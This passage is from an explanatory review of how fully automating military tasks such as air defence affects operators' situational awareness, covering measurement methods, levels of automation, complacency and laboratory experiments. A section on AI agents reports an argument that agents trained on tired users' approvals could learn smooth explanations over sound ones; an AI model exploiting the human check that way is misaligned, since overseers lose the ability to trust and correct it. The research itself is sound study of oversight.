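# Full automation of military tasks and human situational awareness

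## What full automation and situational awareness mean in military work

Military automation is the use of machines for work that soldiers, sailors and aircrew would otherwise do, such as steering an aircraft, tracking objects on radar or firing a weapon. Full automation means that a machine carries out a whole task, from sensing to action, with no human step required. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study by the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, describes an example on the F-16 fighter. Software continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, calculates possible escape paths, takes the controls at the last possible instant and then returns control to the pilot with the wings level. Situational awareness means that the people around such machines perceive what is going on, understand what it means and project what will happen next.

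### Two claims about full automation

It is an empirical claim that full automation can leave people with a poorer grasp of the situation and that this can harm the mission. It should be treated separately from the argument, made on principle, that some military functions should never be fully automated because technology cannot determine the conduct of war.

The empirical claim is true only if people who work beside a fully automated task know less than they would if they did part of it themselves, and the mission depends on something they need that missing knowledge for. It counts against automating a particular task only if the damage also outweighs the gains in speed, accuracy or staffing. Because the claim is only that full automation can cause such damage, a few well-documented kinds of task are enough to establish it, but it doesn't settle how to judge any particular system.

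*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive association between situational awareness and task performance. Because the association is only moderate, some people may have understood the situation and still performed badly. The association also does not show that losing awareness causes failure, since skilled operators may be better at both staying aware and performing the task.

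The argument of principle needs reasons that do not depend on the faults of present machines, because "never" also covers machines that nobody has built yet. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015), a defence analyst and former infantryman, called machine intelligence brittle, meaning that it fails badly outside its programmed limits. He made an exception for major advances in methods such as neural networks, so this reason could stop applying. He also wrote that war will remain a clash of wills, which is the kind of reason the argument needs because it does not depend on the state of computing.

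Either claim could be true without the other. Operators might understand events very well while working with a machine that still should not decide whom to attack. An automated minesweeper might weaken its crew's understanding of the minefield even if nobody thinks the automation is wrong in principle.

### Situational awareness and its measurement

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, the human-factors engineer who was the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* appeared. Its three levels are perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an air-defence operator may see a new track on a radar screen, which is a series of detections that the system attributes to one object. Perception is noticing the track and reading its position, height, speed and heading. Comprehension is realising that the object is outside the airliners' corridor,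 is descending towards an air base and has not answered an electronic request to identify itself. That pattern suggests an attack, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look much the same. Projection is expecting the object to reach the base in two minutes, and two friendly fighters returning home to cross its path before then. Whether the operator fires, waits or warns the fighters depends on that projection, which will be wrong if there is an error in perception or comprehension.

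*Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley's slides for a talk on airliner cockpits, lists what aircrew need to know in a tactical situation. The list includes an object's type and capabilities, its likely intentions, how imminent the threat is and how much confidence the information deserves. It also includes the modes and settings of the crew's own automation. So an air-defence operator's situational awareness includes knowing whether the battery is set to fire by itself.

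A person can have one level of awareness and lack the next. Endsley's slides illustrate this with the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered a one-letter code for a radio beacon into the navigation computer, but its database assigned that letter to a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked off course. The pilots took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back. The aircraft kept descending throughout. In Endsley's reading, the pilots knew their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close the terrain was. She separates local awareness, which serves a single goal such as following the programmed path, from global awareness, which spans several goals and lets a person judge which one matters now. The navigation display supported local awareness well but global awareness poorly.

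Researchers have to infer awareness from something they can record. In Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation without warning and ask participants questions that have right answers, such as where the nearest unidentified track is, which track is the greatest threat and which will arrive first. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used SAGAT with thirty students who had to eliminate targets moving across a screen. They froze the simulation at three random moments in the trials that measured awareness. They tested how students coped with automation failure in separate trials, so that the freezes could not distort those results.

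The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is simpler. Participants rate their own awareness on numbered scales after the exercise. This is inexpensive and doesn't interrupt the exercise, but an operator can't lower his rating for missing a track he never noticed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together covered at least 477 studies, reports that most comparisons found no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to probing questions. Self-ratings tended instead to follow people's confidence and workload. Participants who performed well may also rate their awareness highly even when it was poor.

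That review recommends SAGAT as the best current practice among 38 tools, with reservations about how easy it is to use. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, point out that such methods are limited in real-world settings because they need to freeze the task, and they tested recordings of brain activity as a substitute on groups of 24 and 29 people. The methods are also limited because their questions cover only what the researcher thought to ask.

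The case against self-rating also rests on limited evidence. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, all the available evidence on the validity of self-ratings came from one analysis by Endsley, who judged them by their agreement with probing techniques, including her own. The logical objection to SART still holds, but the size of SAGAT's advantage is less certain than the recommendation suggests. Some researchers doubt that situational awareness is a single thing and regard it as a label for a variety of mental processes.

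The freeze is the larger difficulty for military questions because nobody can stop a battle to question the operators. Investigators of real engagements have to use logs, testimony and actions to reconstruct what people understood, while laboratory researchers can score that understanding against a known answer.

### Stages and degrees of automation

Designers traditionally gave each task either to a person or to a machine. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied arrangements in between. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), a framework many later studies use, divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. In air defence, radar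 detects objects, software joins the detections into tracks and estimates what each object is, a program ranks the threats and assigns a missile to one, and a launcher fires the missile.

The degree of automation depends on how many of these stages the machine covers and how much it does at each. A battery whose software only draws the tracks has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the software also picks the target, even though a person must still give approval before the battery fires.

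Kaber and Endsley used a ten-level scale with slightly different divisions. Monitoring covers most of the gathering and analysis, while the choice of action splits into generating options and selecting one. Five of the ten levels show the range:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
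| Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Supervisory control and full automation differ only in whether a person shares the monitoring. The broad definition of full automation covers both, because at both levels the machine can go from sensing to action without a human step. The U.S. Air Force study uses a narrower definition, which reserves "full autonomy" for functions in which nobody can intervene, and it puts the F-16's collision-avoidance software in that class. Readers who compare experiments have to check which definition each one uses, because a study of "supervisory control" may have tested people who watched a machine do the entire task.

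Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work as well as taking some of it away. An air-defence operator who no longer selects targets may instead have to check the software's selections, or watch a screen for its rare errors.

### In, on and out of the loop

People discussing military automation usually describe a person's position in relation to a loop. With a person in the loop, a missile battery launches nothing until the operator presses a button. With a person on the loop, the battery launches by itself while the operator supervises and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

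These terms describe a person's authority but not what that person knows. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop" in AI systems generally, that such labels convey little about what control or oversight is taking place. They distinguish two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the equipment. In an information loop, people want to know what is happening but do not normally expect to act, as when they ask a colleague to keep them in the loop.

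A person can be in the information loop but not the control loop, or the reverse. For example, a commander might watch live video from a drone but be unable to redirect it. An operator might control which targets are approved, but approve every one the software recommends without knowing why it was chosen. That operator would satisfy a rule requiring human approval while adding no judgement to the decision.

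Driving researchers have built the distinction into their definitions. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) reports the work of an expert group from Europe, North America and Japan whose members found they disagreed about what "the loop" meant. They settled on two tests, physical control and monitoring. A driver in the loop does both, and a driver on the loop monitors without controlling. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at the road. By this standard, an air-defence operator who has a working stop button but is not paying attention is out of the loop, although military usage places that operator on the loop.

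Kaber and Endsley use "out of the loop" even more broadly, to include supervising, monitoring, and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions, because in each case the person has left direct, real-time control. The term has this sense in the "out-of-the-loop problem." People who only monitor an automated task are slower or worse at noticing when the automation fails and at taking over. The problem can therefore affect someone who has full authority to intervene.

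### Why awareness matters when a machine does the whole task

When a machine does a whole task, sometimes nobody needs to understand what it is doing. An F-16 pilot gains nothing from following the software's calculation of escape paths, because the pilot has no time to use the knowledge. Merat and colleagues reason similarly about cars. They do not treat a crash as a human-factors issue if the manufacturer intended no human supervision.

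In much military work, however, a person may have to take the task back. The U.S. Air Force study predicted that this need would persist, because more complex hardware and software have more opportunities for failures and bugs, and adversaries create situations the designers never considered. Whether the person can return to manual control then depends on what they understand at that moment.

Related tasks may also use the same information. An operator who sorts tracks into friendly and hostile may use the results to warn friendly aircraft, alert the next battery and tell the base to take cover. When software takes over the sorting, the warnings still have to go out. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a study of how to divide work between people and machines, cites research that found an advantage in keeping operators at least partly aware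 of sub-tasks, even fully automated ones. It also cautions against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for the result.

People still command when tasks are fully automated. Scharre expected them to do so "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task". Merat and colleagues' account of driving helps show what a commander would still need to know. They describe three nested loops: steering and braking from moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and navigation over minutes or hours. An air-defence equivalent would be guiding one missile, fighting off one raid, and deciding which bases to protect and how many missiles to save for tomorrow. They stress that in manual driving, activity in each loop affects the others, and the same is true of an air-defence battery. For example, a commander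 who must ration missiles needs to know if the automated system has been firing two at every cheap drone.

Full automation of a task therefore still leaves people to choose the purpose, allocate the forces and decide when to stop, whereas full automation of an operation would give those decisions to machines too. The advisory office behind the 2015 U.S. Air Force study did not expect operations to be fully automated. It judged that people would always need to control autonomous systems, if only at the level of the task or mission, and to coordinate them with other forces. Its judgement concerned what effective operations require rather than what engineers could build.

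Forces can also move toward an automated operation one task at a time. Suppose software detects, classifies and assigns targets and fires at them, while other software moves missiles between batteries. The commander still sets the goals but sees the fighting mostly through summaries the software produces. According to the same study, the more functions a system controls, the more it needs to communicate its actions to the people it works with. A finding that automating one task did not harm awareness doesn't show how automating ten linked tasks would affect a commander's understanding of the battle.

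## Why automating a task can weaken human understanding of it

People learn a situation largely by working in it. An air-defence operator who sorts radar tracks by hand has to compare each object's height, speed and heading with those expected of an airliner or a bomber. After an hour, the operator knows which tracks looked doubtful and why. When software does the sorting, the operator sees the same screen but does not need to make the comparisons.

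Many explanations of this loss go back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard people as unreliable try to replace them with machines. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also check that the machine works and take over when it doesn't. Operators therefore face the hardest cases with little practice, because the machine handles the ordinary ones.

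### Watching instead of doing

According to Bainbridge, operators controlling a plant keep in mind predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than a list of readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to take over quickly from a machine, such as an operator whose software fails during an air raid, lacks that time and acts on minimal information.

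Operators can handle data without regaining awareness of the situation. Making them write a log was a traditional way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also wondered whether a very clear display might teach operators less, since people remember information better when they have to work out its meaning. This was speculation, and she accepted that such displays help people react quickly.

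Passive monitoring also fails because people cannot sustain their attention. Bainbridge relied on experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an alarm must detect rare faults because people cannot monitor for them, which leaves open who would notice a broken alarm. Doing the task manually helps only partly, because operators notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for the task but may be as poor as passive monitors at noticing changes in the others.

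### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine too little because one assumes it is working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested for it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a study for the U.S. Navy and NASA. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers warned them that the software would miss some faults, which they had to catch themselves.

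One group used software that caught the same share of faults in every ten-minute block, either 87.5% or 56.25%. The second group's software alternated between those rates. The second group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while the first group caught far fewer. The first group improved after the researchers switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, but never reached the second group's level.

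Whether the steady software was good or poor made no significant difference. So the experiment supports the claim that people stopped checking a machine that behaved consistently, which is narrower than the usual claim that complacency grows with reliability. The researchers suspected that the same problem would appear at 99% reliability or above, but did not test this.

Complacency also depends on having other work to do. When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This is consistent with the half-hour limit, which applies to screens on which almost nothing happens, whereas the 1992 simulation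 produced sixteen faults every ten minutes. An air-defence operator could lose vigilance on a quiet night and also fail to check the software during a raid.

### Lost feedback and poor mental models

People who control something by hand usually see the result within seconds and can correct their mistakes. Bainbridge pointed out that they make the same kinds of mistake when setting up automatic equipment, but often get no feedback that would reveal them. The pilots at Cali had this problem when they selected the wrong radio beacon, because the aircraft followed their instruction accurately.

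Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is too large to control. For example, an autopilot might hold an aircraft level against a growing imbalance, then return control to the pilot when the aircraft is already hard to fly. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than decline gradually, though engineers often consider gradual decline a virtue in people.

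Even a person with perfect attention may be unable to check the machine. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The person monitoring the computer therefore cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that people can follow, although this gives up some of the speed that justified automating the task.

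To judge a machine's results, people need a mental model, an idea of how the machine works, so that they know what to expect and where to look. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count shows that the problem occurs and can kill people, but not whether automation made flying more dangerous overall, because it omits the accidents that automation prevented.

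### Fading skill

Skilled plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argued that experts who only monitor an automated process gradually perform more like novices, because fine timing fades without use. When they take over, they may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Correcting their errors also adds work at a difficult time, since people usually take over because something has gone wrong and they need to take unusual actions.

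Knowledge also fades, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have controlled the process themselves. A military force could likewise see no problem until the last people who had done the job by hand retired.

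Practice can slow this loss. Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control in each shift, or simulators where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely need to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. That would reduce the savings on staff that often motivate automation.

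She also recognised that manual recovery is sometimes the wrong goal. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. These rules fit air defence badly because a battery can stop firing at once, but doing so during a raid leaves its base undefended.

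### From automation to AI

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) summarized these causes as the "automation conundrum". As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of critical information and less likely to be able to take over. She based this on several decades of research, but designers cannot use it to predict how much a given gain in reliability will reduce people's ability to take over.

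In her 2023 paper she argued that AI makes the conundrum worse. Much modern AI relies on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to. It may also change as it learns, so an operator's accurate mental model can become wrong within months. Its weaknesses depend partly on gaps in its training examples, and users have usually never seen those examples.

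People are poor judges of their own awareness, so they may not notice when they need to pay closer attention. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45% reported greater complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and tired driving. People checking an AI's advice also tend to start from its recommendation and then look for evidence about it, so their agreement is not an independent second opinion. Advice in fluent prose may lack the signs of doubt, such as old or conflicting data, that people normally use to judge information.

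Endsley's opening point, that AI was still not very intelligent, described the systems of early 2023, and much of it no longer applies to later ones. But her other arguments describe difficulties that grow as AI becomes more capable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After many harmless requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says. Users also get less practice at the underlying work, so their later approvals are worse informed.

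Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will exploit this weakness in the human check by favouring smooth explanations over sound ones.

This position paper relies mostly on studies of office work, programming and essay writing, and on users' own reports. Part of its argument applies easily to an officer who approves one recommended target after another. The feedback loop applies only if the military system's developers use those approvals to train it.

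Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise as events unfold. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow overseers for months or years could show that people fail to adapt.

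They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired user may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead. Endsley is more hopeful, citing two meta-analyses in which people had better awareness when the system showed them what it was perceiving and doing. She agrees, though, that detailed explanations are of little use to someone who has to decide in seconds.

### How automation can free attention

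According to an opposing account, automation can improve awareness by freeing limited attention for everything else. An operator who no longer sorts tracks may know less about each track but more about the raid as a whole.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues found some support for this in another experiment in the same report. Twenty-four young adults did the joystick, gauge and fuel tasks, and for three of the four groups the researchers automated one task for ten minutes at a time. Automating one task generally helped people do the others, so that they tracked the target more accurately and noticed gauge faults faster, but these gains shrank with practice. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control, though ten minutes is too short a break for skill to fade. People had patchy knowledge of the automated task, reporting between a quarter and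 a half of the small irregularities the researchers had inserted into it.

Bainbridge discussed similar evidence from two studies. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In the other, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly it from moment to moment. They reported planning in less depth when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them.

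*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) applied the attention argument to military AI. Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that machines could handle technical detail while people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. Her example of trustworthy automation is the F/A-18 fighter's launch from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick and monitor closely, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The example is good evidence that a machine can outperform an expert at a brief, predictable task, but little evidence about awareness over a long battle. Kahn also regards over-reliance as the main danger of military AI.

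The attention account assumes that unused attention remains available. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls. If so, automation would help an overloaded operator but might leave one who already had little to do with no extra attention for the wider situation. Endsley's position lies between the two. She accepts that a driver using an autopilot can look around more and may sometimes be more aware as a result. At other times the driver's mind wanders, so awareness becomes more variable.

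Employers may also fill the attention that automation frees with more work. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of slides on large technical systems, lists smaller crews and control of several platforms by one person among the pressures behind automation. If a force automates track-sorting and then assigns each operator three batteries, the added work takes up the freed attention. The argument that automation frees attention is therefore strongest where the workload is high, the automated task is predictable and the force leaves its people time to use that attention.

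### When full automation is worth the loss

Weaker understanding can be acceptable if the machine is good enough. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how good it must be. Suppose an air-defence battery can use either full automation or partial automation, in which the operator still does some of the work. Each percentage is how often the battery deals with an incoming object correctly.

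| Invented success rates | When the machine works | When the machine fails and people must recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 98% | 30% |
| Partial automation | 93% | 70% |

Let p be the share of cases in which the machine fails. The overall success rates are:

Full automation: 0.98(1 − p) + 0.30p = 0.98 − 0.68p

Partial automation: 0.93(1 − p) + 0.70p = 0.93 − 0.23p

If the machine fails in a fraction p of cases, full automation succeeds at a rate of 0.98 − 0.68p and partial automation at a rate of 0.93 − 0.23p. Full automation is better when 0.45p < 0.05, or when p is below about 11%. If the machine fails in 5% of cases, full automation succeeds about 95% of the time and partial automation about 92%. If it fails in 20% of cases, full automation succeeds about 84% of the time and partial automation about 88%.

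This treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that an ordinary miss, made while the machine is working, costs 1 unit, and a machine failure from which nobody recovers costs 10, perhaps because it can end with the battery firing on a friendly aircraft. The average cost per case is then:

Full automation: 0.02(1 − p) + 10 × 0.70p = 0.02 + 6.98p

Partial automation: 0.07(1 − p) + 10 × 0.30p = 0.07 + 2.93p

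Full automation now costs less only when 4.05p < 0.05, so p must be below about 1.2%. If the machine fails in 2% of cases, full automation succeeds more often but costs more.

The calculation uses a 30% recovery rate however rarely the machine fails. If Endsley's conundrum is right, recovery should get worse as failures become rarer. Suppose engineers cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%, below the original threshold, but operators then recover from only 10% of failures. With partial automation unchanged, the threshold drops to about 0.8%, so full automation is still the worse choice. Even if operators never recovered, full automation would be the better choice at failure rates below about 0.7%. The conundrum therefore means full automation has to be more reliable, but does not rule it out.

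The calculation also assumes that p is fixed, but an enemy can change it. An attacker who discovers a flight path or decoy that the software misreads will use it again, possibly against every battery that runs the same software. Failures will then cluster during a raid, when operators have the least time to recover. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5% in peacetime trials and an enemy raises it to 5% for one night. With the original recovery rates, full automation would cost about a third less than partial automation in the trials and about 70% more on the night of the attack.

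## Laboratory experiments on how much of a task to automate

Whether full automation is worthwhile depends partly on how well people recover when it fails. Researchers have measured this recovery by giving volunteers the same task with different degrees of automation and then making the automation fail.

In an early experiment of this kind, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* reports that after the program failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive work, since people had been receiving the program's decisions instead of solving the problem themselves.

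This supports both parts of the empirical claim on a small scale, because people knew less and then performed worse. It does not prove that the missing knowledge caused the delay, since people who have just lost a helpful program may also be slow because they are out of practice or have to switch methods. The harm was to speed, and how much this matters depends on the time available. A ship's navigator in open water has time for a slow decision, but an air-defence operator with two minutes to act may not.

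### Ten ways to divide one task

Endsley's later experiment with thirty students covered all ten levels of the scale she developed with Kaber. A short 1997 paper and a longer 1999 one appear to describe the same experiment, so they should not count as two independent results.

Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for boxes that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to decide which to deal with first. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of these, the computer returned the whole task to the student for one minute at three random moments.

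Kaber and Endsley found that no single level was best on every measure:

| Measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | The student made the choices and the computer helped carry them out | The student and computer generated options together |
| Boxes missed | The computer generated the options, or shared that work, at two of the higher levels | Manual control |
| Recovery after a failure | The student still took part in carrying out each action | The student had lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process |
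| Understanding of priorities and progress | The computer chose which box came next, or shared the choice | Manual control and the other levels |

Full automation was one of the levels at which students understood the task better, so understanding did not decline steadily as machines did more. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the lighter workload, which left students more time to look at the boxes. Students' scores on questions about perception and projection did not differ significantly between levels, so the gain was limited to understanding.

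Students' understanding also did not predict how well they recovered. At the level called automated decision making, the computer chose from options that it and the student had generated, then carried out its choice. Students at this level understood the task relatively well and missed few boxes, but they recovered poorly when the computer stopped helping. Kaber and Endsley suggested that working on a queue of future boxes had distracted them from what was happening at the time. An air-defence operator who has lined up ten engagements might similarly understand the priorities of a raid but be slow to notice that the launcher has stopped responding.

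The longer paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported the same contrast. Automating the choice of action was associated with higher awareness and lower workload but improved performance only slightly. Automating the actions themselves improved performance most while the system worked, but made recovery worse when it failed.

However, every box was a legitimate target, so participants only had to choose the order in which to deal with them. An air-defence operator also has to decide whether an object is hostile, and may learn about it by making that decision. The experiment therefore does not show that operators would understand a raid better if software chose the targets.

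### The case for intermediate automation

Kaber and Endsley used these results to argue for intermediate automation, in which people and computers share a task. Like Bainbridge, they objected to leaving operators with whatever the computer cannot do, because designers who do this consider how the computer normally performs but not how the person will perform when it fails. They wanted designers to divide each task according to the abilities of both the person and the computer, in normal operation and during failures.

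The argument is sensible, but the data do not identify a safe middle level of automation. Batch processing, in which students chose the boxes and the computer worked through the queue, was among the best levels for output but among the worst for recovery. Performance was also significantly worse when students and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Designers who follow the advice to keep people involved still have to find out which kind of involvement helps.

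### The trade-off across eighteen experiments

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help more in normal conditions and do more harm when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the idea in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had earlier tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

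Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they show no consistent relationship.

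| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Four of the five averages differed from zero by a statistically significant amount, and the workload result fell just short. The benefit in normal operation was the most consistent finding. Performance after a failure generally became worse, but the figure of −0.34 measures only how consistently it did so across conditions. To weigh the benefits of automation against its drawbacks, a designer would need to know how many seconds people lost or how many errors they made.

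As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two (both by Endsley and Kaber), and showed no relationship in four. The meta-analysis also counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice or missing a problem that the automation had not flagged. That is reasonable if nobody measured awareness directly, but it partly assumes the link between poor awareness and poor performance that researchers want to test.

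The workload result also needs some caution. The meta-analysis recorded workload as rising strongly with automation in the thirty-student experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's own report that workload was lower when the computer made the choice.

The meta-analysis found the greatest danger where automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after return to manual control. A proposed explanation is that people remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves. For air defence, this would mean that software which ranks threats is less risky than software which also selects the target. But only two of the six experiments appear in the results for return to manual control, so there is little evidence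 for the figure of −0.90. The explanation also conflicts with Endsley and Kaber's experiment, where students understood more when the computer chose.

These results weakened the general case for intermediate automation. The meta-analysis found no level of automation up to which the benefits came without drawbacks, so a middle level would give up some performance in normal operation and still carry some risk. It made a narrower recommendation that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where return to manual control is a serious concern. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* reports a consistent result from an experiment on weapon release, in which people responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to fire.

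### Letting the operator choose what to automate

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015), Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a U.S. government centre for nuclear research, proposed adaptable automation as a way around this trade-off. With this approach, the operator decides which parts of a task to hand to the machine and can take them back. It differs from adaptive automation, which changes the division of work as workload or events change.

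The first experiment by Le Blanc and colleagues, with 101 psychology students, found no difference between adaptable and intermediate automation. However, the students had only an hour with the system, and many lost control of the simulated plant and never regained it. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited sixteen employees of the laboratory, four of whom had worked as process operators, and each spent about ten hours on the task. Before starting the scored trials, each participant had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown.

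The participants ran an imaginary chemical plant in which they had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within set limits. Customers changed their orders and pumps failed. With intermediate automation, the software proposed each correction and the participant accepted or dismissed it. Full automation ran everything unless the participant stepped in. The researchers counted how many seconds in a given minute at least one reading was outside its limits:

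| Type of control | Minute before a change of order | Minute after production resumed | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Full automation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Full automation was best in normal operation and worst after a fault. Adaptable automation let participants keep more of the plant under manual control. It performed much like full automation in normal operation, but people still recovered more slowly after a fault. Giving operators the option of manual control therefore does not ensure that they will be ready for a failure.

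Compared with manual control, full automation reduced the time spent outside the limits by 5.7 seconds in an ordinary minute but increased it by 10.9 seconds in the minute after a fault. If every second outside the limits were equally harmful, full automation would be the better choice unless faults affected more than roughly a third of all minutes. The calculation changes if a fault can end in disaster. Safety shutdowns after a fault were about twice as frequent under full automation as under manual control, but one participant had 23 of them, which makes the averages unreliable.

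Part of the delay may have come from the controls rather than from poor understanding. A participant already running a pump by hand only had to adjust its flow, but one using full automation first had to switch the pump to manual. A better switch might therefore have reduced the delay without changing anyone's awareness.

Recovery took far longer under full automation, but scores on the freeze questions hardly changed, which is another reason to doubt that awareness explains the whole difference. On recent events, participants scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under full automation. On which readings were currently outside their limits, they scored 6.83 out of 7 under manual control and about 6.95 with each kind of automation. Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that more automation led to poorer awareness, but these differences are tiny and one goes the opposite way. The questions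 may have been too easy, because a participant with a stable plant could usually answer that nothing was wrong.

### Professional operators in a realistic control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the lumberjack effect. They considered the evidence for it in complex work weak, and tested it with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

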